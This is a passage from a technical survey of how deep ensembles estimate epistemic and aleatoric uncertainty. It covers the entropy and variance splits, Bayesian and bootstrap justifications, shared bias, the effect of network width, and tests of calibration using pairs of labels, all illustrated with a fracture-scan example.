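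Later work by the same group, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), treats both measures as special cases. It starts from the cross-entropy between the prediction in use and the true distribution. The true distribution is unknown, so the builder has to choose a stand-in. The prediction in use can come from one chosen member, the average, or a member drawn at random each time. The stand-in can be one reference model, the average, or each member in turn. These choices give nine measures. The table shows the six that don't use a single reference model, calculated for the four-member example.

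| Prediction in use | Aleatoric | Epistemic, average as the truth | Epistemic, each member as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member at 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.320 |
| The averaged prediction | 0.673 | 0 | 0.137 |
| A random member | 0.560 | 0.113 | 0.250 |

The usual split is in the bottom row, under "average as the truth". It applies when someone predicts with a randomly chosen member, although nearly everyone who builds an ensemble predicts with the average. If the average is both the prediction and the truth, the two match exactly, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. In this framework, "aleatoric" refers to the randomness in whichever prediction someone uses, not to a property of the patient or the scan.

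The choice of measure matters if only one member is deployed and the others just monitor it. In tests with ten-member ensembles on four image datasets, Schweighofer and colleagues found that measures centred on the deployed member best identified that member's mistakes. For predictions from the average, the pairwise total was best, but it only slightly outperformed ordinary entropy, scoring 90.30 against 90.23 on a measure of accuracy as the most uncertain cases are set aside. The mutual information and the pairwise epistemic measure also ranked familiar images in nearly the same order, so switching between them is unlikely to change much for an ensemble that predicts with its average, at least on data like these.

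### What the software offers

The entropy split remains the standard choice in software. Hofman and colleagues compare four uncertainty libraries and list Shannon entropy as available in all of them, but variance-based measures only in their own, *probly*. For ordinary ensembles, *probly* averages the members' predictions, takes the entropy of that average and splits it as above. Its benchmark uses ten members for a deep ensemble and 100 passes for MC dropout, so the finite-ensemble bias is greater for the deep ensemble.

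The library also has measures for credal sets, which are sets of plausible predictions with no weights attached. Such a set can include every prediction that lies between the members' predictions, which for the four members is the range from 0.3 to 0.9. The highest entropy in that range is 0.693, at 0.5, and the lowest is 0.325, at 0.9. The gap of 0.368 can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It does not depend on how many members make each prediction. Adding ten members at 0.6 would leave the gap unchanged, whereas the mutual information would fall from 0.113 to 0.032. The gap is therefore a cautious choice when a single outlying member might be right, but one badly trained member can inflate it.

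Hofman and colleagues also describe measures of how far the members' predictions are from complete certainty, and a general framework that derives a split from any strictly proper scoring rule. In this framework, the log score gives the entropy split and the Brier score gives the variance split.

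## What disagreement between members measures and what it misses

The formulas for epistemic uncertainty can be applied to any set of predictions, so what they measure depends on why the predictions differ. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, so their disagreement about a scan measures how much retraining the network with another seed would change the prediction. Anyone who uses this disagreement as a measure of ignorance needs a reason to think that sensitivity to the seed reflects a lack of knowledge. Researchers have offered a Bayesian reason and a frequentist one.

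### Members as samples from a posterior

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that deep ensembles are themselves a good Bayesian method. They think an ensemble can approximate the full Bayesian average better than methods that sample around a single solution, because separate training runs end in different regions of good weights.

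Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, work out the assumptions this needs in regression. Suppose the outcome follows a Gaussian whose mean and variance the network predicts, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. Then the log posterior of the weights $\theta$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = \log p(D \mid \theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

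Ordinary training with weight decay maximises this expression, so each trained network is at a local maximum of the posterior. If we replace the posterior with equal point masses at these maxima, Bayesian averaging gives exactly the mixture of Gaussians that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use.

Hoffmann and Elster call the point masses a crude approximation, because the true posterior has some width around each maximum. Ignoring that width can make the epistemic uncertainty much too small. Their remedy leaves the training unchanged and afterwards puts a Gaussian of variance $\gamma_m$ around the last-layer weights of each member. For a single numerical outcome, the epistemic variance becomes

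$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \gamma_m\|\phi_m(x)\|^2,$$

where $\phi_m(x)$ is the input to the last layer. If the members' means have a variance of 0.04 and the new term is 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The correction hardly matters when noise in the outcome dominates the total. It matters more to someone who wants to know the underlying curve, since the noise is then irrelevant.

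The equal weights are harder to justify. A posterior weights each region of networks by its probability, which depends on how well those networks fit the data and how large the region is, whereas an ensemble weights a region by how often training ends there. Suppose networks that detect fractures from the outline of the bone have 90% of the posterior probability and networks that rely on swelling around it have 10%, but training from random starting weights leads to each kind equally often. A large ensemble would then be split about evenly between them, and adding members would only bring the split closer to 50/50. This error affects both the averaged prediction and the predicted mixture, since they use the same weights.

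The two sides also disagree about what happens as data accumulate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues distinguish Bayesian averaging, which gradually selects one model, from ensembles, which combine several. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) accepts this distinction for some ensembles but not for deep ones. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on one explanation, and the members of a deep ensemble should converge on it too. Their disagreement should therefore fall as the training set grows, which is a testable prediction.

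### Retraining on slightly different data

Jain and Bates, in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, try to justify deep ensembles without treating the members as posterior samples. They start from the mutual information that an exact Bayesian would calculate after $n$ training examples, and show that for large $n$ it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2(x)}{p_k(x)},$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the true probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k^2(x)/n$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. This is the approximation for members that nearly agree, applied to samples from the posterior. The argument has three steps.

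1. Expand the entropy of each posterior sample's prediction around the average prediction.
2. Average over the samples. The first-order terms cancel, because the deviations from an average sum to zero. The second-order terms leave half of each probability's variance divided by the probability itself.
3. Use the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows that with plenty of data the posterior approaches a Gaussian. Its variance is $\mathcal{I}^{-1}/n$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely one example determines the weights. Multiplying by the gradient of $p_k$ on both sides turns uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about $p_k$.

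The simplest case is a model that does not use the scan and estimates one overall probability $p$ of a cast from $n$ patients. The variance of its estimate is $p(1-p)/n$, so the formula gives a mutual information of $1/(2n)$ whatever $p$ is. This is about 0.005 nats with 100 patients and half that with 200.

The Fisher information also determines how much a fitted model would vary if someone collected a new dataset of the same size. The bootstrap can estimate this frequentist quantity. Jain and Bates repeatedly give every training example a random weight and fit the model to the weighted data. They draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so every example contributes to each fit, whereas ordinary bagging leaves some out. They then apply the usual entropy split to the resulting predictions. They prove that the ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to this bootstrap estimate tends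 to 1 as $n$ grows. In a simulation with logistic regression, 100 bootstrapped fits and 100 samples from the exact posterior gave almost the same epistemic uncertainty.

For a neural network, each bootstrapped prediction depends on both the reweighted data and the seed. Training with several seeds on each reweighted dataset lets us split the uncertainty estimate into a part due to resampling and a part due to seeds. Suppose training with two seeds gives predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 on one dataset, and 0.7 and 0.3 on another. The dataset averages are 0.7 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.6.

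| Quantity | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the overall average | 0.673 |
| Mean entropy of the two datasets' averages | 0.652 |
| Mean entropy of the four predictions | 0.560 |
| Resampling part, 0.673 − 0.652 | 0.021 |
| Seed part, 0.652 − 0.560 | 0.092 |

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the original data instead of reweighted copies, so their disagreement measures only the part due to the random seed. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) had earlier split the variance of predictions in a similar way.

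Jain and Bates measured both parts on four classification tasks. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. They also trained a small network on features that a pretrained network extracted from 900 photographs of skin lesions, and fine-tuned a small language model on 120,000 news articles. For each task they trained $B$ networks on each of $B$ reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary deep ensemble of $B$ networks, for a total of 110 networks when $B$ was ten.

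| Task | $B$ | Resampling part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation, deep ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The relative sizes are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs. The seed part was larger on every task, and the deep ensemble measured it well. The slopes imply that, for the sum of the two parts, the deep ensemble's estimate was about 78% of the bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 and 54% to 62% on the other tasks.

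The true shares are probably a little higher. Averaging over only $B$ seeds leaves some seed variation in each dataset's average, so the estimated effect of resampling includes it. If the predictions differ only slightly and the runs are independent, this adds about $1/B$ to the first ratio. For ImageNet that is 0.25, half the reported value.

The theorem supports deep ensembles much less than the experiments do. It assumes that every fit finds the best possible weights and that, with enough data, only one set of weights is best. The seed would then make no difference, so the theorem doesn't cover the disagreement caused by different seeds, which accounts for most of the estimate in practice.

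The large-sample formula can't hold for these networks. Its average over inputs like the training data is the number of weights divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that gives 110 nats, but the entropy of ten classes is at most 2.3 nats. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, including the assumption that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities.

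Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. This is reasonable advice for making the averaged prediction less dependent on the seeds. It won't help with a kind of fracture missing from the training set, because every new member will also be trained without examples of it.

### How much variation the seeds leave out

A bootstrap can only reweight the examples that someone has already collected. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, used simulated data instead, so they could draw completely new training sets. Their inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

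$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise variance} = x^4.$$

Below 0.4, the curve oscillates about seven and a half times with hardly any noise. Above 0.4, it is smooth but the outcomes are noisy. A good method should report mostly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mostly aleatoric uncertainty above it.

The variance of predictions from 200 networks, ten trained with different seeds on each of 20 datasets, serves as a reference because it includes the effects of both the data and the seeds. The table compares it with the epistemic variance from several methods and gives each method's bias, the average deviation of its predictions from the true curve.

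| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| MC dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |

The deep ensemble's variance was only 17% of the reference variance with 100 examples and 31% with 500, much lower shares than in Jain and Bates's experiments. Very small training sets may explain some of the difference, since a new draw of 100 points can miss an entire oscillation that the old draw contained. The bootstrap ensemble did no better than the deep ensemble, which supports Jiménez and colleagues' objection that resampling one dataset is limited by the points it contains. MC dropout's variance hardly changed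 with five times as much data, as we would expect from Osband and colleagues' criticism.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This advice suits the deep ensemble, the bootstrap and MC dropout, but the Laplace approximation gave about a hundred times the reference variance with 100 examples. They attribute such high values to a failure to learn the data. A builder therefore needs to know whether a particular method tends to overestimate or underestimate.

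Leaving out variation between datasets is a flaw only in the predicted mixture. Estimating how much the averaged prediction would change if the models were trained on other data does not alter the averaged prediction itself.

### Errors that all the members share

Members can agree and still be wrong. In regression, the expected squared error of a member drawn at random is

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(\hat f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{variance}},$$

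where $f$ is the true mean outcome, $\hat f$ is the member's predicted mean, and $\bar f$ is the average of such predictions over all datasets and seeds. Any of the proper scoring rules gives a similar three-part sum. The squared bias is a lack of knowledge as much as the variance is, but the members' disagreement can only reflect the variance.

Bias that the members share is usually counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a fracture takes ten weeks to heal on average, with a noise variance of 1, and three members predict 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1 weeks. The variance of their means is 0.007, while the squared bias is 9. Members with a variance output fit it to their squared errors, so each will tend to predict a variance of about 10. The ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then about 10, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is almost zero.

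The total is about right here, so an interval around the averaged prediction would be wide enough but centred in the wrong place. But the split is badly wrong. A hospital that relied on it would conclude that healing times are unpredictable and that more data wouldn't help, even though nine tenths of the expected error comes from a mistake that better training could correct.

Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern on the left of their simulated data, where the deep ensemble failed to learn the fast oscillations. Its epistemic estimate was low there, and its aleatoric estimate was high even though the outcomes had almost no noise. With more data the members became more confident, but the error remained. They compare bias directly with epistemic variance, although variance is in squared units. Squaring the ensemble's average bias of 0.147 gives 0.022, which is still about three times its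 epistemic variance of 0.007.

Even a large network, which can in principle represent almost any function, can be biased. Training on a finite dataset needs regularisation, such as weight decay or early stopping, and this pulls the fitted function away from the truth. Regularisation also makes the members more alike, so increasing the weight decay could lower the estimated epistemic uncertainty while the bias grows.

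Physicists separate statistical errors, which shrink as measurements accumulate, from systematic errors, such as those of a badly calibrated instrument. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classes variation between datasets and training runs as statistical, and a model's bias as systematic. If the model can't represent the truth, the bias persists even with infinite data and perfectly stable training. The paper treats distribution shift as a further source of epistemic uncertainty, because the split into bias and variance assumes that the test data come from the same process as the training data.

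Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, quotes Jiménez and colleagues' conclusion that current methods are "fundamentally incomplete" and partly defends those methods. Jiménez and colleagues measure bias separately for every input, whereas Hoarau groups all inputs that receive the same predicted mixture and checks whether the outcome occurs as often in that group as the mixture's mean implies. A model that passes this test can be trustworthy in Hoarau's sense even though some of its individual predictions are biased. For example, two scans might both receive a mixture with a mean of 0.6 when the true probabilities of a cast are 0.9 and 0.3. The true probabilities average 0.6, so the prediction is correct for the pair even though it is wrong for each patient.

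Hoarau also proves that in a model that passes, the spread contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. So even when an ensemble is well calibrated, we can't tell from its disagreement which way its prediction is wrong. Jiménez and colleagues advise looking for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues (2022) question whether the disagreement between an ensemble's members adds anything to what a single network can provide.

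Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They tested the ensembles on shifted images, such as newly collected, blurred or foggy photographs of the same classes. The members disagreed more on the shifted images, as earlier researchers had found, but the individual members were also less certain about these images. For images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same whether the images were ordinary or shifted. The remaining differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

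By contrast, a separate demonstration found that the posterior variance from exact Bayesian inference stayed higher on unfamiliar data even after a similar adjustment. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members shouldn't be treated as true posterior samples, though they take no position on whether ensembles are approximately Bayesian.

This result about the predicted mixture comes from a test in which all the shifted images belonged to classes the networks had learned. The test didn't include unfamiliar classes, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, where Fort and colleagues found strong disagreement. It also compared groups of images rather than individual ones. The members can be equally uncertain on average about two scans but disagree more on one of them, and this difference may be useful even if it doesn't identify shifted data.

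Abe and colleagues also compared ensembling with making one network larger. The Brier score of the averaged prediction is better than the members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, so disagreement on an image equals the benefit of ensembling on that image. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single network four times as wide had similar Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set, and both improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one, about as high as expected for two ensembles of equal quality. Disagreement therefore seems to show where a larger network would do better.

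A third experiment used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained. A single network's error on ordinary images closely predicts its error on shifted ones, and the same relationship held for ensembles. Ensembles were more accurate on shifted images only to the extent that their accuracy on ordinary images predicted. The results were the same for likelihood and the Brier score, and for MC dropout, BatchEnsemble and ensembles of mixed architectures.

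These last two experiments are about the averaged prediction. They give good reason to consider one larger network when the goal is accuracy or well-calibrated probabilities, though Abe and colleagues concede that ensembling is a reliable way to improve a network and that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. But a single network gives only one predicted distribution, so it can't distinguish an ambiguous scan from a clear one that it hasn't learned to read.

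### Why disagreement shrinks as the members grow

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) give mathematical support for the connection between disagreement and network size in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study a simplified network with $D$ hidden units whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. If the network has more hidden units than training examples, it can fit the data exactly, and training the output weights from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights.

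Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such networks is the same function as a single, infinitely wide network. In an illustration with six training points, the average of 10,000 networks was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide one. Variance is the expected squared distance from the average, so for a member's prediction $h(x)$ and the infinitely wide network's prediction $h_\infty(x)$,

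$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

In other words, disagreement measures how far a member's prediction would move if the member became infinitely wide.

Whether this also measures uncertainty depends on the random units. If their outputs follow a Gaussian process, the variance with $N$ training examples is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big) = r^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|^2}{D-N-1}.$$

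Here $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty, and $\|h_\infty\|^2$ is a constant that measures the complexity of the fitted function. The ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty in exactly the same order as the Gaussian process, but the size of its variance depends on the width. With 100 training examples, increasing the width from 201 units to 1,101 makes the variance ten times smaller, even though the training data haven't changed.

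With ordinary ReLU units, even the ranking can differ. When the inputs have few dimensions, a unit's outputs on the training points can determine its incoming weights, and therefore its output on a new point. This dependence changes the variance by different amounts for different inputs. Dern and colleagues conclude that in general the variance doesn't match any conventional notion of uncertainty.

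That conclusion is a little strong, because their general formula still contains the factor $r^2(x)$. The variance is zero wherever the Gaussian process is certain, so the two measures are related, even though one can't replace the other. The exact result also applies only to regression with fixed hidden units and no regularisation, although it holds approximately with a little regularisation. Real networks learn their hidden weights, so for them the result offers an explanation of what Abe and colleagues observed but doesn't prove it.

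Kirsch's *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, whose members agree because each has averaged away its internal differences. Kirsch trained simple networks of increasing width on handwritten digits and found that their disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell while accuracy stayed about the same. Splitting large trained networks into smaller ones recovered some of the lost disagreement, which suggests that the differences were still inside them.

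Kirsch connects this to the theory of infinitely wide networks, where he says every random start leads to the same function. This appears to be true only if the networks' outputs are zero or negligible before training. Otherwise, part of each network's random initial function remains after training on inputs away from the training data, so even infinitely wide members disagree there. Kirsch calls the connection speculative, and his measurements don't depend on it.

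If wider networks depend less on their seeds, a deep ensemble of them correctly shows less variation between seeds. But widening the networks doesn't add training data, so the uncertainty due to limited data, which the ensemble misses, may fall less or not at all. The averaged prediction doesn't get worse, and may well improve.

Inputs can also keep their ranking when disagreement collapses. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, even though the gap in average uncertainty between the two had narrowed. But explicit ensembles of ensembles slowly got worse at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers as the groups grew. Because disagreement shrinks, a hospital that sends scans to a radiologist whenever disagreement exceeds a fixed level would have to choose a new level after moving to wider networks, or it might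 send hardly any.

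## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

The disagreement between an ensemble's members depends on their random seeds, their width and the errors they share, so a builder has to check the uncertainty estimates against real outcomes. One label per input is enough to test the averaged prediction, but testing the predicted mixture, and therefore the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, requires at least two labels for some inputs.

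### What one label per input can test

Suppose a group of scans all receive the averaged prediction $p$, and a fraction $r$ of these patients need a cast. The expected Brier score in the group is

$$(r-p)^2 + r(1-r).$$

The first term penalizes miscalibration. The second depends on how well the model separates patients, because it is small when the frequency in each group is close to 0 or 1. Log likelihood splits in a similar way. A model can therefore improve its score by separating patients better, even if its probabilities stay just as miscalibrated.

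The expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration alone. It sorts the $N$ predictions into bins, compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{frequency}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\,\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose 600 scans have an average prediction of 20% and 25% of those patients need a cast, while 400 scans have an average prediction of 80% and 70% need one. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.

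Small bins make the ECE too large. In a bin of 100 scans with predictions near 50%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.04, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The ECE also doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes between patients, so it is most useful when reported with a proper score.

### Recalibrating after averaging

Averaging calibrated members usually gives an underconfident prediction. Suppose half of all patients need a cast, and each of two members always predicts either 80% or 20% and is calibrated. Suppose also that the members make their errors independently among patients who need a cast, and among those who don't. When both predict 80%, the chance of a cast is

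$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.94,$$

because each prediction adds evidence to the other. Their average is still 80%.

Real members share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but it doesn't depend on independence. Let $Y$ be 1 for a cast and 0 otherwise. For a calibrated prediction, the covariance with $Y$ across patients equals the variance of the prediction itself. Averaging this equality over the members gives

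$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{Var}(p_m) \ge \mathrm{Var}(\bar p).$$

The two sides are equal only if the members agree on every patient. If they ever disagree, the average can't be calibrated, and a straight line fitted to the outcomes against $\bar p$ has a slope above 1, so the real frequencies are on the whole more extreme than the averaged predictions.

Individual neural networks are often overconfident. Averaging their predictions helps by lowering confidence, but it may lower it too much or too little. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2021) found that ensembling can worsen calibration when the members are trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and tends to make networks less confident. They recommend recalibrating after averaging, which could halve the ECE of a standard deep ensemble when there was little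 training data.

The usual method is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The builder chooses $T$ to maximize the likelihood of held-out data. In the two-member example, $T = 0.5$ changes 80% to 94% and leaves 50% unchanged, so the average becomes calibrated. Recalibrating each member before averaging would change nothing here, because both members are already calibrated.

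Recalibrating only the ensemble's average prediction can make the estimate of epistemic uncertainty negative, which is invalid. Suppose both members predict 80%, giving a mean entropy of 0.72 bits, and recalibration moves the average to 94%, which has an entropy of 0.32 bits. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average minus the members' mean entropy, so the estimate is −0.40 bits. The builder can avoid this by applying one shared temperature to all the members, chosen so that their average is calibrated. The epistemic estimate then can't be negative, though the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may still be wrong.

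A model that is well calibrated on data like its training set may be poorly calibrated when the data change. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested many methods on increasingly corrupted images and other shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on data like the training set but fell behind as the shift grew, and deep ensembles held up best overall. In later experiments by Abe and colleagues, however, ensembles did only about as well under shift as one would expect from their scores on ordinary data. A hospital that starts using a new scanner therefore needs labelled scans from that scanner to check the calibration, whichever method it uses.

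### Testing the mixture with pairs of labels

If two doctors label each scan independently, we can tell a set of ambiguous scans from an even mix of clear positives and clear negatives. The doctors will disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones. With only one label per scan, the two sets look the same, because about half the labels are positive in each.

The same comparison can test any predicted mixture. Suppose the four members predict 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for a group of scans. A prediction of $p$ implies that two doctors will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which gives 0.18, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.42, with an average of 0.38. Suppose the hospital then collects two opinions on each scan and finds the following.

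| | Both "no cast" | Opinions differ | Both "cast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the mixture | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| Observed | 17% | 46% | 37% |

Both rows imply that 60% of all opinions are "cast", so the averaged prediction is right and passes every single-label test. But the ensemble splits the total uncertainty incorrectly between aleatoric and epistemic. The Brier entropy $4p(1-p)$ is twice the probability that two labels differ, so the real aleatoric uncertainty averages 0.92, compared with the ensemble's estimate of 0.76. The total is 0.96, so the epistemic uncertainty should be 0.04. The ensemble's estimate is 0.20 because its members disagree far more than the patients' true probabilities vary.

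With more than two outcomes, the chance that two labels for the same input differ is the average over inputs of $1-\sum_y p(y)^2$, the unscaled Brier entropy. A builder can therefore measure the aleatoric part by counting disagreements, without estimating the outcome distribution for any single input. With 500 pairs of labels, an observed disagreement rate of 46% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a prediction of 38% would be clearly too low.

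Pairs can also reveal errors that all the members share. Suppose every member predicts 0.6 for scans that any doctor would find clear. The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.96 and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. It predicts that the labels will differ in 48% of the pairs, but the hospital will find that they differ in none. More generally, if the observed rate of disagreement is well below the predicted rate, a better model could learn some of what appears to be noise.

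The two labels have to be independent given the scan. If one in six second opinions simply repeated the first, a real disagreement rate of 46% would look like 38%, and the faulty ensemble would pass. Different doctors should read the scan without seeing each other's answers, and the hospital should choose them at random from the population whose opinions the model predicts. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a health outcome happens only once per patient, so their method works for doctors' opinions about a fracture but not for how the patient heals.

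Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) developed the theory of the two-label case in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They call a predictor second-order calibrated if it correctly gives the mean and covariance of the true probabilities across inputs it doesn't distinguish. They prove that this property is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels, so a calibrated model of pairs determines a second-order calibrated predictor, and vice versa.

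Their method trains one network to predict a pair of answers, and lets it see the first answer while it predicts the second. If the network already knows the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't help, because the answers are independent given the input. If it doesn't know them, the first answer is a useful clue. The variance of the true probability of answer $y$ is

$$V(y) = \hat p(y)\,\big(\hat p(y \mid y) - \hat p(y)\big),$$

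where $\hat p(y \mid y)$ is the predicted probability that the second answer is $y$ when the first one is. In the hospital's data, 60% of opinions are "cast", and a second doctor agrees with a first opinion of "cast" in $0.37/0.60$, or 61.7%, of cases. The variance is therefore $0.6 \times 0.017 = 0.01$, a fifth of the ensemble's 0.05.

Johnson and colleagues also show that an ensemble can make the opposite mistake and underestimate its error. In a simulated problem where the true probability changes rapidly near one point, the ensemble failed to fit the changes even with a large training set, yet its members agreed closely. A pair model also underfitted that region, but its variance estimate matched its actual error. This example uses a single made-up function, but large networks also underfit in places, so the same failure could occur in practice.

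### Higher-order calibration

Two labels determine only the mean and variance of the true probabilities. Higher-order calibration requires the whole mixture to be right. For a higher-order predictor $f$, the level set $[x]$ contains every input that receives the same predicted mixture as $x$:

$$[x] = \{x' : f(x') = f(x)\}.$$

Each of these inputs has its own true distribution of outcomes, and these distributions together form a real mixture, $f^*([x])$. Ahdritz and colleagues call the predictor higher-order calibrated if $f(x) = f^*([x])$ for every $x$.

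An exact match is too much to expect, so they measure the error with the Wasserstein distance,

$$W_1(\pi,\pi^*) = \min\ \mathbb{E}\,\|p-p^*\|_1.$$

The minimum is over all ways of pairing the distributions in the predicted mixture $\pi$ with those in the real mixture $\pi^*$, and $\|p-p^*\|_1$ adds up the differences in probability over the outcomes. In the worked case, suppose half of the patients have a true probability of 0.7 and half have 0.5, which would produce exactly the observed pairs. The best pairing matches the members at 0.9 and 0.7 with 0.7, and those at 0.5 and 0.3 with 0.5. The probability of a cast then differs by 0.1 on average between matched distributions, as does the probability of no cast, so the error is 0.2.

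Higher-order calibration guarantees that the aleatoric estimate is correct on average within each level set. The proof takes one line. If the predicted and real mixtures are identical, then any function has the same average over both, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim f(x)}[H(p)] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*\sim f^*([x])}[H(p^*)].$$

The left side is the ensemble's aleatoric estimate, and the right side is the average true entropy of the inputs in the level set. Similarly, the epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. The theorem holds for any concave measure of uncertainty and requires no assumptions about how the data are generated.

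The guarantee also means that epistemic uncertainty measures how much the true distributions vary among inputs that the predictor treats as the same. A deep ensemble's disagreement measures sensitivity to the random seed, so there is no general reason for it to match this variation. The guarantee applies to groups of inputs, so an average aleatoric uncertainty of 0.92 doesn't mean that every scan in the group has that value, and the predictor can't identify the ones that differ.

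A predictor can be perfectly higher-order calibrated without being useful. For example, it could ignore the scan and give every patient the distribution of true probabilities across the whole population. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty would correctly be large, because it doesn't distinguish between patients. A useful predictor is calibrated and also has little epistemic uncertainty.

Getting the aleatoric part right isn't enough either. If every scan is unambiguous, a model that is always certain of the wrong answer still correctly estimates zero aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a predictor is higher-order calibrated if and only if its aleatoric estimates are correct for every concave measure, including measures that treat the outcomes differently. Entropy and the Brier version treat all outcomes alike, so they can't detect this model's error. A builder who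 compares pair disagreement should also check the average frequencies.

### What $k$ labels can establish

Nobody observes the true distribution for a single scan, so the full definition can't be checked directly. The $k$-label version replaces each true distribution with the proportions in a $k$-snapshot. With two labels, the proportion of "cast" opinions can be 0, one half or 1, and the test compares each value's predicted frequency under the mixture with its observed frequency. In the worked case, 4% of the probability has to move from 0 to one half and another 4% from 1 to one half for the two to match. The two-label error is 0.08, compared with a full error of 0.2.

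Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the $k$-label error can never exceed the full error. If an ensemble fails the test with pairs, more labels per scan won't clear it. Passing is weaker evidence. A predictor of $k$-snapshots with a $k$-label error of at most $\epsilon$ has a full higher-order error of at most

$$\epsilon + \frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{2\sqrt{k}},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outcomes.

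The extra term comes from the sampling noise in a snapshot. With $k$ labels, the proportion for an outcome of probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. Summing this maximum over the outcomes gives the bound. For two outcomes, the bound is 0.71 with two labels and 0.1 with a hundred, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. For ten outcomes and 50 labels, it is 0.71. This is higher than necessary, because ten outcomes can't all have a probability of one half. Accounting for that reduces the term to $\sqrt{(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)/k}$, or 0.42.

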